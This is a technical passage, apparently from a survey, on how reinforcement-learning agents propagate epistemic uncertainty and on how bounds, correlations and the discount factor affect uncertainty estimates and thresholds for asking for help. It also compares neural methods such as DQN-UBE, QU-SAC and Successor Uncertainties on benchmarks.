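| Independent copies | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| W on the loop | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Exact equation on the loop | −0.24 | – |
| Exact equation, local term clipped at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B with Qmax = 10 | 35.6 | 5.97 |

Clipping the local term at 0 removes the negative variance, but the agent then appears to have no uncertainty. An agent that asks for help when the standard deviation exceeds 1 should do so here, but it won't if it uses W or either version of the exact equation.

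Replacing the mean model's value with the true mean of 3.54 raises W to 0.94, still below the correct variance of 2.97. The exact equation gives 1.82 in its original form but almost exactly 0 in the form w − g, although the two forms are equal when the assumptions hold. Taking the variance directly across sampled models gives the correct answer because each sampled model keeps the same X throughout.

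More data does not correct W's relative error, because the recursion for W multiplies the local variance by too small a factor. It treats the error at each visit to a state as separate, which gives a factor of 1/(1 − 0.567) = 2.31. The second-order formula from Mannor and colleagues, which allows states to recur, instead multiplies the local variance by the square of the expected discounted number of visits, here 2.70² = 7.30. When X is equally likely to be 0.68 or 0.72, the true variance is 0.0174. Mannor's formula gives 0.0173, while W is 0.0055. With the wider uncertainty in the table, Mannor's formula gives 1.73, which is too low but still much closer than W.

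B stays above the true variance in this example only because its local term is so large. The proof that B is an upper bound doesn't cover this loop, and B can fall below the true variance in other loops. Suppose the machine earns 1 per step while it runs but loses 1 per step forever once it stops. X is either 0.992 or 1, with equal probability, and γ is 0.99. The value is then either 11.6 or 100, so the true variance is about 1,953. With Qmax = 100, B is only about 1,652.

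A task can be unrolled consistently by keeping separate data for every copy of a state. O'Donoghue and colleagues' table-based formula uses a separate visit count for each combination of state, action and time step. If the prior treats the time steps as unrelated, the copies are independent. But the agent can't then use what it learned at one time step at any other. A robot that had tried a door a thousand times, always on its tenth step, would have no data on that door if it arrived on the eleventh. For a task of 40 steps, it would have to learn 40 sets of transition probabilities when one would be enough.

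### When do correlations matter?

Correlations can also arise without a loop. Suppose the robot must pass through two corridors to make a delivery worth 10, with no discounting. In each corridor, the chance of getting through is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, depending on whether a cleaner tends to leave trolleys there. The rows of the table differ only in how the two chances are related, while the robot's uncertainty about each corridor stays the same.

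| Relation between the corridors | Possible values | True variance | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cleaner works in both, so the chances are equal | 8.1 or 2.5 | 7.84 | 4.76 |
| The corridors are independent | 8.1, 4.5 or 2.5 | 4.08 | 4.76 |
| Trolleys are a problem in exactly one corridor | 4.5 | 0 | 4.76 |

A positive correlation between the two chances raises the variance of the route's value, and a negative one lowers it. W is the same in all three cases because it uses only the uncertainty about each corridor separately. When both corridors have the same cleaner, W is too low. When exactly one corridor is known to have the problem, the route's value is certain, but W still gives a standard deviation of 2.2.

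Correlation between *alternative* next states is less harmful. In the earlier fork example, the two routes are equally likely and their values each have a variance of 4. If the correlation between those values is ρ, the fork's true variance is 2 + 2ρ, which ranges from 0, when the errors always cancel, to 4, when they always coincide. W is 4 whatever the correlation, so it remains an upper bound. The exact equation gives 2 + 2ρ because it uses the values of both routes within each sampled model.

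The upper bound holds even when alternative states the agent might reach are correlated with each other, but it can fail when the current step is correlated with a later step on the same run. Loops automatically create this second kind of correlation because both steps share the same unknown.

### One weight, many states

Function approximation creates correlations even in tasks where no state repeats. Suppose a network estimates the reward in each state from its features as φ(s)ᵀθ, where θ is a list of uncertain weights with covariance matrix Σ. The errors in two states then have covariance

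Cov[ r(s), r(s′) ] = φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s′)

O'Donoghue and colleagues use the same kind of expression for their local term, but only with s = s′. The recursion never uses the terms that link different states.

Suppose a run passes through ten different states, all with a single feature equal to 1, and the weight has a variance of 0.01. Without discounting, the UBE adds ten variances of 0.01 and gets 0.1. But an error in the weight changes all ten rewards by the same amount, so the true variance is 10² × 0.01 = 1. Adding standard deviations would be correct here, although it was a mistake for the chain of independent rewards. If the feature is instead 1 in five states and −1 in the other five, the errors cancel and the true variance is 0, but the UBE still gives 0.1.

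*Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general reason to distrust these estimates. For a distribution over a network's weights to represent uncertainty about the environment, the mean and variance of its predictions have to satisfy Bellman equations at every state and action. A network with too few adjustable weights can't satisfy them all. Flennerhag and colleagues prove that, for a network with n weights in its final layer, the mean and variance are biased under any choice of posterior over models if more than n + 1 state-action pairs have distinct predictions and nonzero temporal-difference errors. They conclude that accurate estimates need a full joint posterior over the network's weights, which is often impractical to maintain.

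One proposal is to measure disagreement about the temporal-difference error of an observed step, r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), instead of disagreement about Q itself. Errors that affect both states equally then mostly cancel. If every estimate is too high by b, the temporal-difference error is off by only (γ − 1)b, which is 1% of b in magnitude when γ = 0.99.

This helps an agent find steps worth exploring, as intended, but the cancellation would be a problem for an alarm. Suppose one network predicts a value of 50 everywhere and another predicts 60 everywhere. Their long-run values differ, with a variance of 25, but their temporal-difference errors at each step are nearly the same, with a variance of only 0.0025.

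Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) keep the covariances in *Successor Uncertainties*. Their method learns *successor features*, ψ(s, a), the expected discounted total of each feature over the rest of the run. Q is then ψᵀθ, and the covariance between any two Q-values is ψᵀΣψ′. In the ten-state example, ψ is 10, so the method gives the correct variance, 10² × 0.01 = 1. A state that the agent visits repeatedly also counts in full. But the method treats the observed transition frequencies as the true probabilities, so it may underestimate uncertainty, as Janz and colleagues acknowledge. It would give a variance of zero for the machine with known rewards and an unknown X.

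They also show that correct variances for individual Q-values are not always enough. In their test task, the agent must make L correct moves in a row, and a single wrong move ends the run. The agent explores by Thompson sampling, drawing a random value for each action. If the draws are independent and symmetric, and the actions in each state have the same mean, the agent completes the sequence with probability at most 2^−L per episode. For L = 20, that is less than one in a million, and changing the variances doesn't help.

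An alarm that checks only the variance of one plan doesn't have this problem, but an agent that compares two plans needs the covariance between their values. Suppose the direct route and a detour both end at the same untried door, and the value of each has a variance of 16. If the two values always rise and fall together by the same amount, their difference has a variance of 0, so the robot can be certain which route is better. If the robot treats the values as independent, it calculates a variance of 32 and may ask for help choosing a route.

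### One unknown rule or a new rule at every step

The two ways of treating the loop correspond to two different environments. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément et al., 2026) calls transition rules *static* if nature draws them once and keeps them for the whole run, and *resampled* if nature draws them independently at every step. A posterior over one unknown environment describes static rules. For the machine, static rules give the true variance of 2.97, while resampled rules give 0.41. Treating the copies as independent is therefore correct if the machine's reliability changes at random from step to step, but not if it is fixed but unknown. When no state repeats and the states are independent, the agent uses each rule only once, so it makes no difference whether the rules are static or resampled.

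When the rules are static and the states include a loop, even the mean value does not satisfy the Bellman equation for the mean model, as in the earlier machine example. In a similar loop that Benyamine and colleagues analyse, the mean value is about 1.39, but putting it into the right-hand side of that equation gives 1.35.

They then ask which ways of scoring uncertain values allow *dynamic programming*, the method of solving a task through equations that link each state's score to the scores of its successors. For a fixed policy, every transition model gives a value, and a *risk measure* turns the distribution of those values into a single score. Examples are the mean, the worst case and the 5% quantile. The theorem concerns non-constant risk measures with two properties:

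- *Law-invariance*: the score depends only on the probability distribution of the value.
- *Monotonicity*: if one plan is worth at least as much as another in every model, its score is at least as high.

The equations must hold for every task, including those with loops, in which the unknown rules for different states are independent and the set of possible rules is convex, meaning roughly that it has no gaps. With static rules, only the worst-case and best-case scores meet this requirement. Benyamine and colleagues call these the *robust* and *optimistic* objectives. With resampled rules, the mean, or *risk-neutral* objective, also meets it. These results apply both to evaluating a fixed policy and to finding the best one.

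The proof first shows that the score must be additive, meaning that the score of the sum of two independent uncertain values equals the sum of their scores. Doubling a value must also double its score. An existing theorem on additive scores, together with further conditions from the Bellman equations, then rules out everything except the worst case, the best case and the mean. A second version of the theorem, which replaces monotonicity with a form of continuity, leaves no valid score for static rules and only the mean for resampled rules.

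### Maximising "mean minus k standard deviations"

A cautious agent might score each plan by its mean value minus k standard deviations. Luis and colleagues' algorithm maximises a score of this form when its risk setting is negative. The score is law-invariant but not monotone, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 under models with a total probability of 0.1, and 0 under the rest. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so with k = 1 it scores −2. An agent that stops whenever the score is negative would reject this plan, even though stopping is worth 0 and the plan is worth at least that under every model.

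The additivity requirement doesn't depend on monotonicity, so it rules the score out anyway. If two independent values have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their sum has a standard deviation of 5, not 7.

This is consistent with the UBE. For a fixed policy, an agent can compute the mean and the variance with two separate recursions and combine them into a score at the end. The problem arises when the agent uses the combined score to choose an action in each state.

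Suppose the robot first completes a job whose value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. It then either leaves its parcel at reception, which is worth exactly 5, or continues to an office, whose value has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3. The two uncertain values are independent, k is 1, and there is no discounting.

| Choice | Score at reception | Score from the start |
|---|---|---|
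| Leave the parcel at reception | 5 | 15 − 4 = 11 |
| Continue to the office | 7 − 3 = 4 | 17 − 5 = 12 |

Continuing to the office scores best from the start, but once the robot reaches reception, stopping there scores better. An agent that works backwards and picks the option with the best score in each state will therefore stop at reception and miss the better plan from the start. This happens even though no state repeats, all the uncertainties are independent and every variance is exact.

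Benyamine and colleagues suggest several ways around the restriction, including adding information to the state, optimising the whole policy directly and propagating a collection of statistics. Another option is to use nested risk measures, which apply the penalty again at every step. These make choices in different states consistent, but for a chain of independent rewards they add standard deviations, so the robot would become too cautious about long plans. If the robot has only a few plans to compare, it can instead sample complete models, evaluate every plan in each one and score the results from its current state. That handles loops and shared unknowns correctly, but the robot could still set out for the office and then switch plans at reception. The designer has to decide whether the robot should keep to its original plan or score the remaining options again when it reaches reception.

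## How do the discount factor and the horizon set the size of the result?

Most examples so far used a discount factor γ of 0.9. Changing γ can change the propagated uncertainty more than a hundredfold even with the same data, so a fixed threshold could stop an agent constantly at one value of γ and never at another.

### Many small uncertainties

Suppose that at every step of an endless task the agent is unsure what comes next, and this adds a variance of c to the next state's value. The errors at different steps are independent. The local term is then γ²c everywhere, and U is the same in every state:

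U = γ²c + γ²U, so U = γ²c / (1 − γ²)

If the errors are perfectly correlated, their standard deviations add, rather than their variances. The total standard deviation is γ√c / (1 − γ), so the variance is γ²c / (1 − γ)². The table shows both cases for c = 1.

| γ | Variance, independent errors | Standard deviation | Variance, fully correlated errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 81 | 9 |
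| 0.99 | 49 | 7.0 | 9,801 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 499 | 22.3 | 998,001 | 999 |

An agent that adds standard deviations when the errors are independent overestimates its uncertainty by a factor of 4.4 at γ = 0.9 and 45 at γ = 0.999. An agent that wrongly assumes independence underestimates it by up to the same factor.

Luis and colleagues point out that U is itself the value function of an "uncertainty MDP" (a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of a task), with local uncertainty as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. This explains why uncertainty has a shorter horizon than value. How far ahead an agent looks is usually measured by the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is the total weight on all future steps. With γ² as the discount factor, it becomes 1/(1 − γ²). This is the original horizon divided by 1 + γ, so it is about half as long when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99,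 the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight on rewards, but the first 50 carry the same share of the weight on variance.

The same arithmetic applies to the errors of a trained value network. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error in a value is exactly the discounted sum of the one-step errors that follow it. At γ = 0.995, uncorrelated errors stop accumulating after about 100 steps, although the effective horizon for value is 200 steps. Without discounting, a 400-step task with a typical one-step error of 0.1 has a value error of about 2 if the errors are uncorrelated and 40 if they all have the same sign.

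One-step errors can all have the same sign for ordinary reasons. For example, they are all positive if every reward is negative and the network shrinks all its estimates towards zero. *Mind Dreamer* calls the γ² discount a necessity, not a tuning choice, but it underestimates the total for such errors.

### Higher stakes at each step

The discount factor also affects the local term, because uncertainty about where an action leads matters in proportion to what the destinations are worth. Suppose a switch determines whether a machine gives a reward of 1 per step forever or nothing. The only uncertainty is in the agent's estimate of the probability of success, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. Success is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the standard deviation of the value is 0.1γ/(1 − γ). That is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, 9.9 at γ = 0.99 and 99.9 at γ = 0.999. The variance grows more than ten-thousandfold, although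 the agent is no less certain about the switch. If success gave a single reward of 1 instead, the standard deviation would hardly depend on γ.

Some methods build this growth into their formulas. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), for example, uses a confidence width for value estimates that is proportional to 1/(1 − γ).

Squaring the value at stake at each step and summing over the horizon suggests that the variance could grow as 1/(1 − γ)³. The bound B from O'Donoghue and colleagues grows this fast because its local term uses the largest possible value at every step. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each action has two possible next states, and the agent has tried each action ten times. The count-based version of B gives a standard deviation of 0.92 times the largest possible value at γ = 0.9, 3.1 times at γ = 0.99 and 10 times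 at γ = 0.999. The true standard deviation can never exceed 0.5 times the largest possible value.

Zhou's tighter bound W grows more slowly because random transitions can't change the expected return by a large share of its maximum at every step. With Dirichlet posteriors, known rewards, a deterministic policy and the same α₀ everywhere, W is the mean model's return variance divided by α₀ + 1. The return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most a quarter of 1/(1 − γ)². With α₀ = 10, the standard deviation from W is therefore at most about 15% of the largest possible value at any γ.

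### How distance dims a warning

The variance weights uncertainty d steps ahead by γ^(2d). Suppose the robot is certain to reach the untried door, whose value of 9 or 1 has a standard deviation of 4. Suppose also that everything on the way is familiar and that the robot asks for help when its standard deviation exceeds 2.

| γ | Weight at 20 steps | Weight at 100 steps | Distance at which the robot first asks for help |
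|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.015 | less than 0.000001 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 692 steps |

If a gate locks behind the robot 20 steps before the door, then at γ = 0.9 the alarm sounds 14 steps too late.

This shrinkage is correct by the task's own measure. The expected reward at the door and its standard deviation both shrink by γ^d with distance, so their ratio stays the same. But γ may not reflect what the overseer cares about. A designer might choose 0.9 because it makes training more stable, even though damage 20 steps from now would be as bad for the owner as damage now.

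*Mind Dreamer* presents the reduced weight on distant uncertainty as an advantage, because it keeps the method from pursuing states that its model has hallucinated. This is a sensible precaution when choosing imagined states for training, but in an alarm it would also hide real hazards.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) measured a similar effect by comparing an agent that plans for reward alone with one that also values the information it expects to gain. On two tasks that call for several observations before acting, the two agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. On a third task, with a single observation action, the discount factor made almost no difference. These agents differ in how they treat expected information rather than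 the variance of a value, but in both cases discounting reduces the contribution of later steps.

### A fixed threshold

In the task with a variance of c at every step, an agent that stops when the standard deviation exceeds 2 will stop if c exceeds 0.94 at γ = 0.9, 0.081 at γ = 0.99 and 0.008 at γ = 0.999. Since local uncertainty shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of visits, the agent would need about 117 times as much data to get below the threshold at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.9.

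A percentile threshold removes the problem of scale, but the discount factor still affects how much distant uncertainty counts. Suppose one state has a variance of 1 from the current step, and another has a variance of 16 from a door 20 steps away. At γ = 0.9, the door contributes 0.24, so the first state ranks higher. At γ = 0.99, it contributes 10.7, so the second state ranks higher.

### Planning with a lower discount factor

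There is a good reason to lower γ when data are scarce, and it conflicts with the needs of an alarm. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the *evaluation* discount factor, which is part of the task, from the *guidance* discount factor, which the agent uses to plan. For a model estimated from n samples of each state and action, with known rewards between 0 and Rmax, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

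loss ≤ Rmax (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

The loss is the most value the agent can lose by planning with its estimated model and guidance factor γ. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, which vanishes as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which rises with γ, partly because errors accumulate over a longer horizon and partly because there are more candidate policies, so it is easier to pick one that looks good only in the estimated model. More data reduces this second loss, so the best γ increases.

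Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and an evaluation factor of 0.99. With 5 to 50 short runs of data, the best guidance factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the amount of data. Choosing γ by cross-validation (testing each candidate on data held back from the model) came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the set of candidate policies appears to grow gradually with γ, which makes γ a usable control. In *POMRL* (2022), the best horizon also lengthened when the agent had better prior knowledge of the transitions.

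However, a more accurate model doesn't always support longer plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model whose one-step errors differed sevenfold. The versions with lower error planned better over short horizons, but over a longer horizon the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, so accuracy may not be the cause.

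If an agent also applies a guidance factor of γ = 0.6 to its uncertainty, the uncertainty at a door five steps away gets a weight of only 0.006, because the uncertainty Bellman equation discounts by γ² at each step. This is a problem for an agent that needs warnings, since the low γ was chosen because data was scarce, and it also hides that scarcity from the warnings.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove a related result in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Planning with a discount of (1 − ε)γ is equivalent to planning for the worst model in a set where each transition follows the original model with probability 1 − ε and otherwise leads to a state drawn from an arbitrary distribution. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 is like assuming a 4% chance at every step of landing in the worst possible state.

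This hidden pessimism can help a great deal when the data are poor. Hu and colleagues trained a standard offline method on 50 recorded runs of a simulated walker, mixed with 100 fragments of random behaviour. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score from 2.1 to 46.6, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Without the random fragments, the same change reduced the score from 62.0 to 52.2. These are averages over only three random seeds, but the gain with the fragments is very large.

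Hu and colleagues call the mechanism coarse because the same discount factor applies to every state and action. It discounts a distant reward equally whether the agent has reached it a thousand times or never. *AdaGamma* (2026) allows finer control by making the discount factor depend on the state. Lowering γ still both makes the policy more cautious and shrinks the propagated uncertainty, so a drop in uncertainty after such a change doesn't mean that the agent has learned anything.

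### Keeping the threshold meaningful

One remedy is to normalise by the value scale, multiplying the standard deviation by 1 − γ. This works for the switch, whose normalised uncertainty stays between 0.09 and 0.1 at all three discount factors. With many small independent uncertainties, it overcorrects, and the normalised figure falls from 0.21 at γ = 0.9 to 0.02 at γ = 0.999. Dividing by γ/√(1 − γ²) instead would fix this but would no longer work for the switch. The right divisor depends on whether the uncertainty comes from one lasting consequence or many small ones, and the agent may not know which. Normalising also doesn't correct for distance, and any penalty for asking for help must be rescaled in the same way before the agent compares it with the uncertainty.

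An agent can use a *fixed horizon* instead of discounting. It then adds up uncertainty over the next H steps with equal weights and ignores everything later. For consistency, the values in the local terms must cover the same H steps. With H = 50, constant local variance adds up to about the same total as at γ = 0.99, but a door counts in full at 49 steps away and not at all at 51.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) shows how much harm such a cut-off can do. In one of its examples, a greedy action earns 1 at each step but leads to an arbitrarily large penalty just beyond the horizon. An agent that considers only the truncated return will choose the greedy action, even with unlimited data. An alarm with the same cut-off would miss any uncertainty about that penalty. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a different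 planning horizon for each state, based on the cumulative model error around it. This rule is meant to limit reliance on a poor model, but using it for an alarm would need care, because shortening the horizon where the model is poor would also hide the later uncertainty.

The agent can instead use a *separate discount for uncertainty*. The simplest version changes only the weight on later uncertainty in the recursion. If the agent keeps γ = 0.9 for its values but replaces γ² with 0.99, uncertainty at a door 20 steps away has a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.015. But the total is no longer the variance of the value the agent is maximising, so its square root doesn't measure how far wrong that value might be.

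A cleaner method is to keep the policy fixed and re-evaluate it with a higher γ in the mean values, the local terms and the recursion. The result is a true posterior variance, but of a value that gives more weight to later rewards than the one the agent maximises. Raising γ in the task itself could change the policy. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which the best action switches from one branch to the other when γ passes 0.5.

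The drawback is a second set of value estimates that are harder to learn. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found evidence that biases in temporal-difference targets accumulate over long horizons, and tuning the training settings didn't remove the problem. If a network that learns U has a constant bias b in its targets, the final error is b/(1 − γ²), or about 5b at γ = 0.9 and 50b at γ = 0.99.

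The designer can choose the alarm's discount factor based on the number of steps over which a warning must persist. To keep 90% of a standard deviation over 100 steps, γ must be at least 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.99895. At that setting, constant local variance accumulates to 474 times its one-step size and a constant bias to about 475 times, so the threshold must be set for that scale.

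## How do neural agents compute propagated uncertainty, and what has it achieved?

A video game has too many possible screens for an agent to keep a posterior for each one, so a neural agent needs a substitute for the local uncertainty term. It also needs a network that learns to propagate uncertainty back from later steps, and a number to report as the final uncertainty. The table compares four designs on these three points. A *critic* is a network that estimates Q-values.

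| Design | Local term | What the agent bootstraps | What it reads out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-UBE (O'Donoghue and colleagues) | Variance of a linear regression on the network's features | The variance | The square root of the variance |
| QU-SAC (Luis and colleagues) | Disagreement between critics | The variance | The square root of the variance |
| Successor Uncertainties (Janz and colleagues) | Uncertainty about the reward for each feature | Expected future features | A variance calculated from those features |
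| Universal value-function uncertainties (Zanger and colleagues) | None | The value of an artificial reward | Squared error against a fixed random network |

### A second output on a Q-network

O'Donoghue and colleagues started from DQN, an agent that learns Q-values for Atari games from screen images. They gave its network a second output, or *head*, which estimates the variance B for each action. Both heads use the features φ(s) that the body of the network computes. After each step from s to s′, the agent chooses its next action a′ by Thompson sampling, with √B as the standard deviation. It then makes these updates:

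1. It calculates the local term φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s), where Σ is the regression matrix for the action it took in s.
2. It adds γ² times the second head's estimate for (s′, a′), unless the episode has ended.
3. It moves the second head's estimate for (s, a) towards this total.
4. It updates the Q-values by ordinary Q-learning and adds the new features to Σ.

Training the second head updates only that head's weights. If it also updated the shared features, the uncertainty signal, which shifts throughout training, would disturb the Q-values. Adding the second head slowed the agent by only about 10%.

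A second version sums the local terms over 150 steps before bootstrapping. Uncertainty then reaches earlier states after fewer updates, but the targets are noisier.

O'Donoghue and colleagues trained each agent on 57 games for 200 million frames, with three random seeds. They also tested an agent that received the square root of the local term as an extra reward. On the scale below, random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 100.

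| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 689 | 21 |
| DQN with novelty bonus | 77 | 473 | 24 |
| DQN-UBE, one-step | 95 | 776 | 26 |
| DQN-UBE, 150-step | 126 | 440 | 35 |

The median is more representative than the mean, because a very high score on *Atlantis* dominates the means. Both UBE agents used the same local term and one-step Q-learning, so the rise from 95 to 126 comes from how the agent propagates uncertainty. The 150-step agent also made progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, scoring about 3,000 after 500 million frames with a slightly stronger exploration setting.

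These results date from 2018 and are now mostly of historical interest. They measure exploration, not whether √B matched the real errors in the Q-values. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic, since Atari games contain loops, the policy keeps changing and the network only approximates both the local term and the recursion. Σ also accumulates features as the network computed them at the time, although their meaning drifts during training. Janz and colleagues later gave old data less weight to address this problem.

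### Adding up bonuses instead of variances

The novelty-bonus agent adds its bonus to the game's reward, so its Q-values mix expected reward with novelty, and an alarm based on them couldn't separate the two. A designer could isolate the novelty by adding a separate value head and training it as if the bonus were the only reward. Its output would be the expected discounted sum of future bonuses. To make it a UBE head, the designer would square the bonus and the discount factor, then take the square root of the output.

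Even if the bonus equals the correct standard deviation at each step, the two heads overestimate uncertainty in different situations. On a chain of H independent rewards, the bonus head's output is √H times too large, as in the earlier comparison. But suppose the delivery robot's route has a known 1% chance of a detour through a new building whose value has a standard deviation of 10, with everything else certain and no discounting. The bonus head correctly gives 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, because the building contributes only 1% of its value to the route's value. The UBE head gives a variance of 0.01 × 10² = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1, which is ten times too large.

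This is the same excess as at the fork, and subtracting the gap term would remove it. Suppose a robot asks for help when its uncertainty estimate exceeds 0.5. Without the correction, the detour would trigger a request if the robot used a UBE head, but not if it used a bonus head.

### Dynamics models, critics and a U-net

Luis and colleagues designed Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC) for tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints. It extends soft actor-critic, in which a network called the *actor* chooses actions and critics judge them. QU-SAC works as follows:

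1. It trains five *dynamics models*, networks that predict the next state and reward. Together they stand in for the posterior over models.
2. It starts from recorded states and imagines short runs. Some runs use a single dynamics model throughout, while others pick one at random for each step.
3. It trains one critic for each dynamics model, using only runs imagined with that model.
4. It trains a further network, the *U-net*, to estimate the propagated variance. The training data are the runs that switch between models, which approximate the mean model in the recursion.
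5. It trains the actor to maximise the average critic's value plus λ√U, along with the usual incentive to vary its actions. A positive λ makes the actor seek uncertainty and a negative λ makes it avoid uncertainty.

Luis and colleagues first considered Zhou's local term w, the positive part of their exact term. They estimated it as before, from the spread in value across the dynamics models' predictions, and got only about 0.001 in many environments.

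The local term can be small even when the critics disagree widely. Suppose the dynamics models' predictions of a robot's position have a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the average critic's value changes by 3 per metre. The resulting values have a standard deviation of 0.03 and a variance of 0.0009, and the exact term would be even smaller. A small local term can still be correct, because it accumulates over many steps, but Luis and colleagues found that it made the U-net hard to train.

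They therefore replaced w with the variance of the five critics' estimates for the current state and action, which is larger and needs no predictions from the dynamics models. However, each critic's estimate already accounts for later steps, so the variance includes uncertainty about those steps. The U-net then adds up these variances along the run and counts the same uncertainty repeatedly.

The corridor example shows the effect. The table assumes an unlimited number of accurate critics and a U-net that has learned its targets perfectly.

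| State | True variance | U-net's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2.39 | 5.99 |
| Corridor | 2.95 | 5.01 |
| Door | 5.00 | 4.05 |

The true variance is highest at the door, but the U-net's estimate is highest at the lift. At the door, the estimate is slightly below the true variance because the training target multiplies the local term by γ², although Luis and colleagues call it an upper bound. The extra uncertainty at a distance may help an agent explore. An agent that stops when uncertainty exceeds a threshold would have to tune that threshold by experiment, since the U-net's output is no longer a variance of the value.

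Luis and colleagues tested exploration on six simulated control tasks with rare rewards and a small penalty for effort. After 500 episodes, QU-SAC with the U-net performed best on four of the six tasks, averaged over five seeds. On the pendulum swing-up task, agents that ignored uncertainty did not explore enough to find the reward. An agent that used critic disagreement without propagating it succeeded on only some seeds.

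They also tested QU-SAC on D4RL, a benchmark in which agents learn from fixed recordings. The tests used 12 datasets from three simulated robots, with λ = −1 throughout. The table shows average scores on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

| Uncertainty penalty | One critic per dynamics model | Two critics per dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Critic disagreement | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Propagated critic disagreement | 70.4 | 70.2 |

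With one critic per model, propagation raised the average by almost 15 points. About 85% of that gain came from one of the three robots, a one-legged hopper. In the last column, the agent trains two critics for each model and uses the lower estimate, a common way to prevent overestimates. Propagation then has no advantage, and agents with no uncertainty penalty do just as well.

Luis and colleagues suggest that a λ of −1 was too strong a penalty in the last column, because the propagated estimates were larger and the paired critics' value estimates were already conservative. But the size of the penalty could also explain some of the gain with one critic. A fairer test would have tuned λ separately for each uncertainty estimate. The best specialised method in their comparison averaged 79.3.

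### Propagating features instead of variances

Successor Uncertainties learns successor features ψ, the discounted feature totals described earlier, and calculates the variance of Q from them as ψᵀΣψ, without bootstrapping any variances. Here Σ represents the agent's uncertainty about how much reward goes with each feature. The agent estimates Σ by Bayesian linear regression on observed rewards.

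The agent learns ψ by temporal-difference learning, with the features in place of the reward. After each step, it moves ψ(s, a) towards φ(s, a) + γψ(s′, a′). Two further training objectives keep its predictions of rewards and Q-values accurate.

Suppose the corridor and the door each have their own feature, and their rewards have posterior variances of 0.01 and 0.5. The robot reaches the door from the corridor with a known probability of 0.8, so with γ = 0.9, its successor features in the corridor are 1 and 0.72. Successor Uncertainties gives the exact variance, 0.01 + 0.72² × 0.5 ≈ 0.27, while a UBE gives 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33. The UBE's result is larger because it averages quantities that are already squared, whereas Successor Uncertainties adds up expected visits before squaring.

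Janz and colleagues designed the method after proving that propagating uncertainty is neither sufficient nor necessary for exploration by posterior sampling. Here, the agent samples Q-values instead of whole models.

Propagation is not sufficient, because the success rate can still be limited to at most 2^−L per episode on a task that takes L correct moves in a row, as described earlier. When all actions in a state have the same mean, each is, by symmetry, as likely to get the lowest draw as the highest. It can't get both, so it gets the highest with probability at most ½, whatever the variances. The draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply across the L states.

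A change of scale shows why propagation is not necessary. If the agent multiplies every sampled Q-value by ten, the variances become 100 times too large, but each sample still has the same best action in every state, so the agent behaves exactly as before.

These objections apply to choosing actions by sampling, not to an alarm that checks the variance of one fixed plan. The alarm depends on the size of the variance, even when a sampling agent's choices do not. If every Q-value were multiplied by ten and the threshold stayed the same, a robot would stop at a tenth of the uncertainty it was meant to tolerate. Janz and colleagues accept that propagation is desirable for exploration methods that use only a mean and a variance, and a stopping threshold uses the same information.

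In an experiment on the task with L correct moves, the UBE agent did no better than an agent that acted at random. Successor Uncertainties solved long versions of the task. Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble of Q-networks, also solved them but needed about 25 times as much computation. The correct action in this task varied at random from state to state. Many earlier tests used the same correct action everywhere, and Janz and colleagues proved that a single-neuron network could solve such a task in a median of one episode while ignoring the state.

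On 49 Atari games, Successor Uncertainties had a median human-normalised score of 209, compared with 160 for Bootstrapped DQN, 107 for the UBE agent and 100 for DQN. It beat the UBE agent on 43 games, but scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the UBE agent scored 499. The 499 matches the score of O'Donoghue and colleagues' one-step version, so the comparison probably left out their stronger 150-step version.

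### When does the recursion converge?

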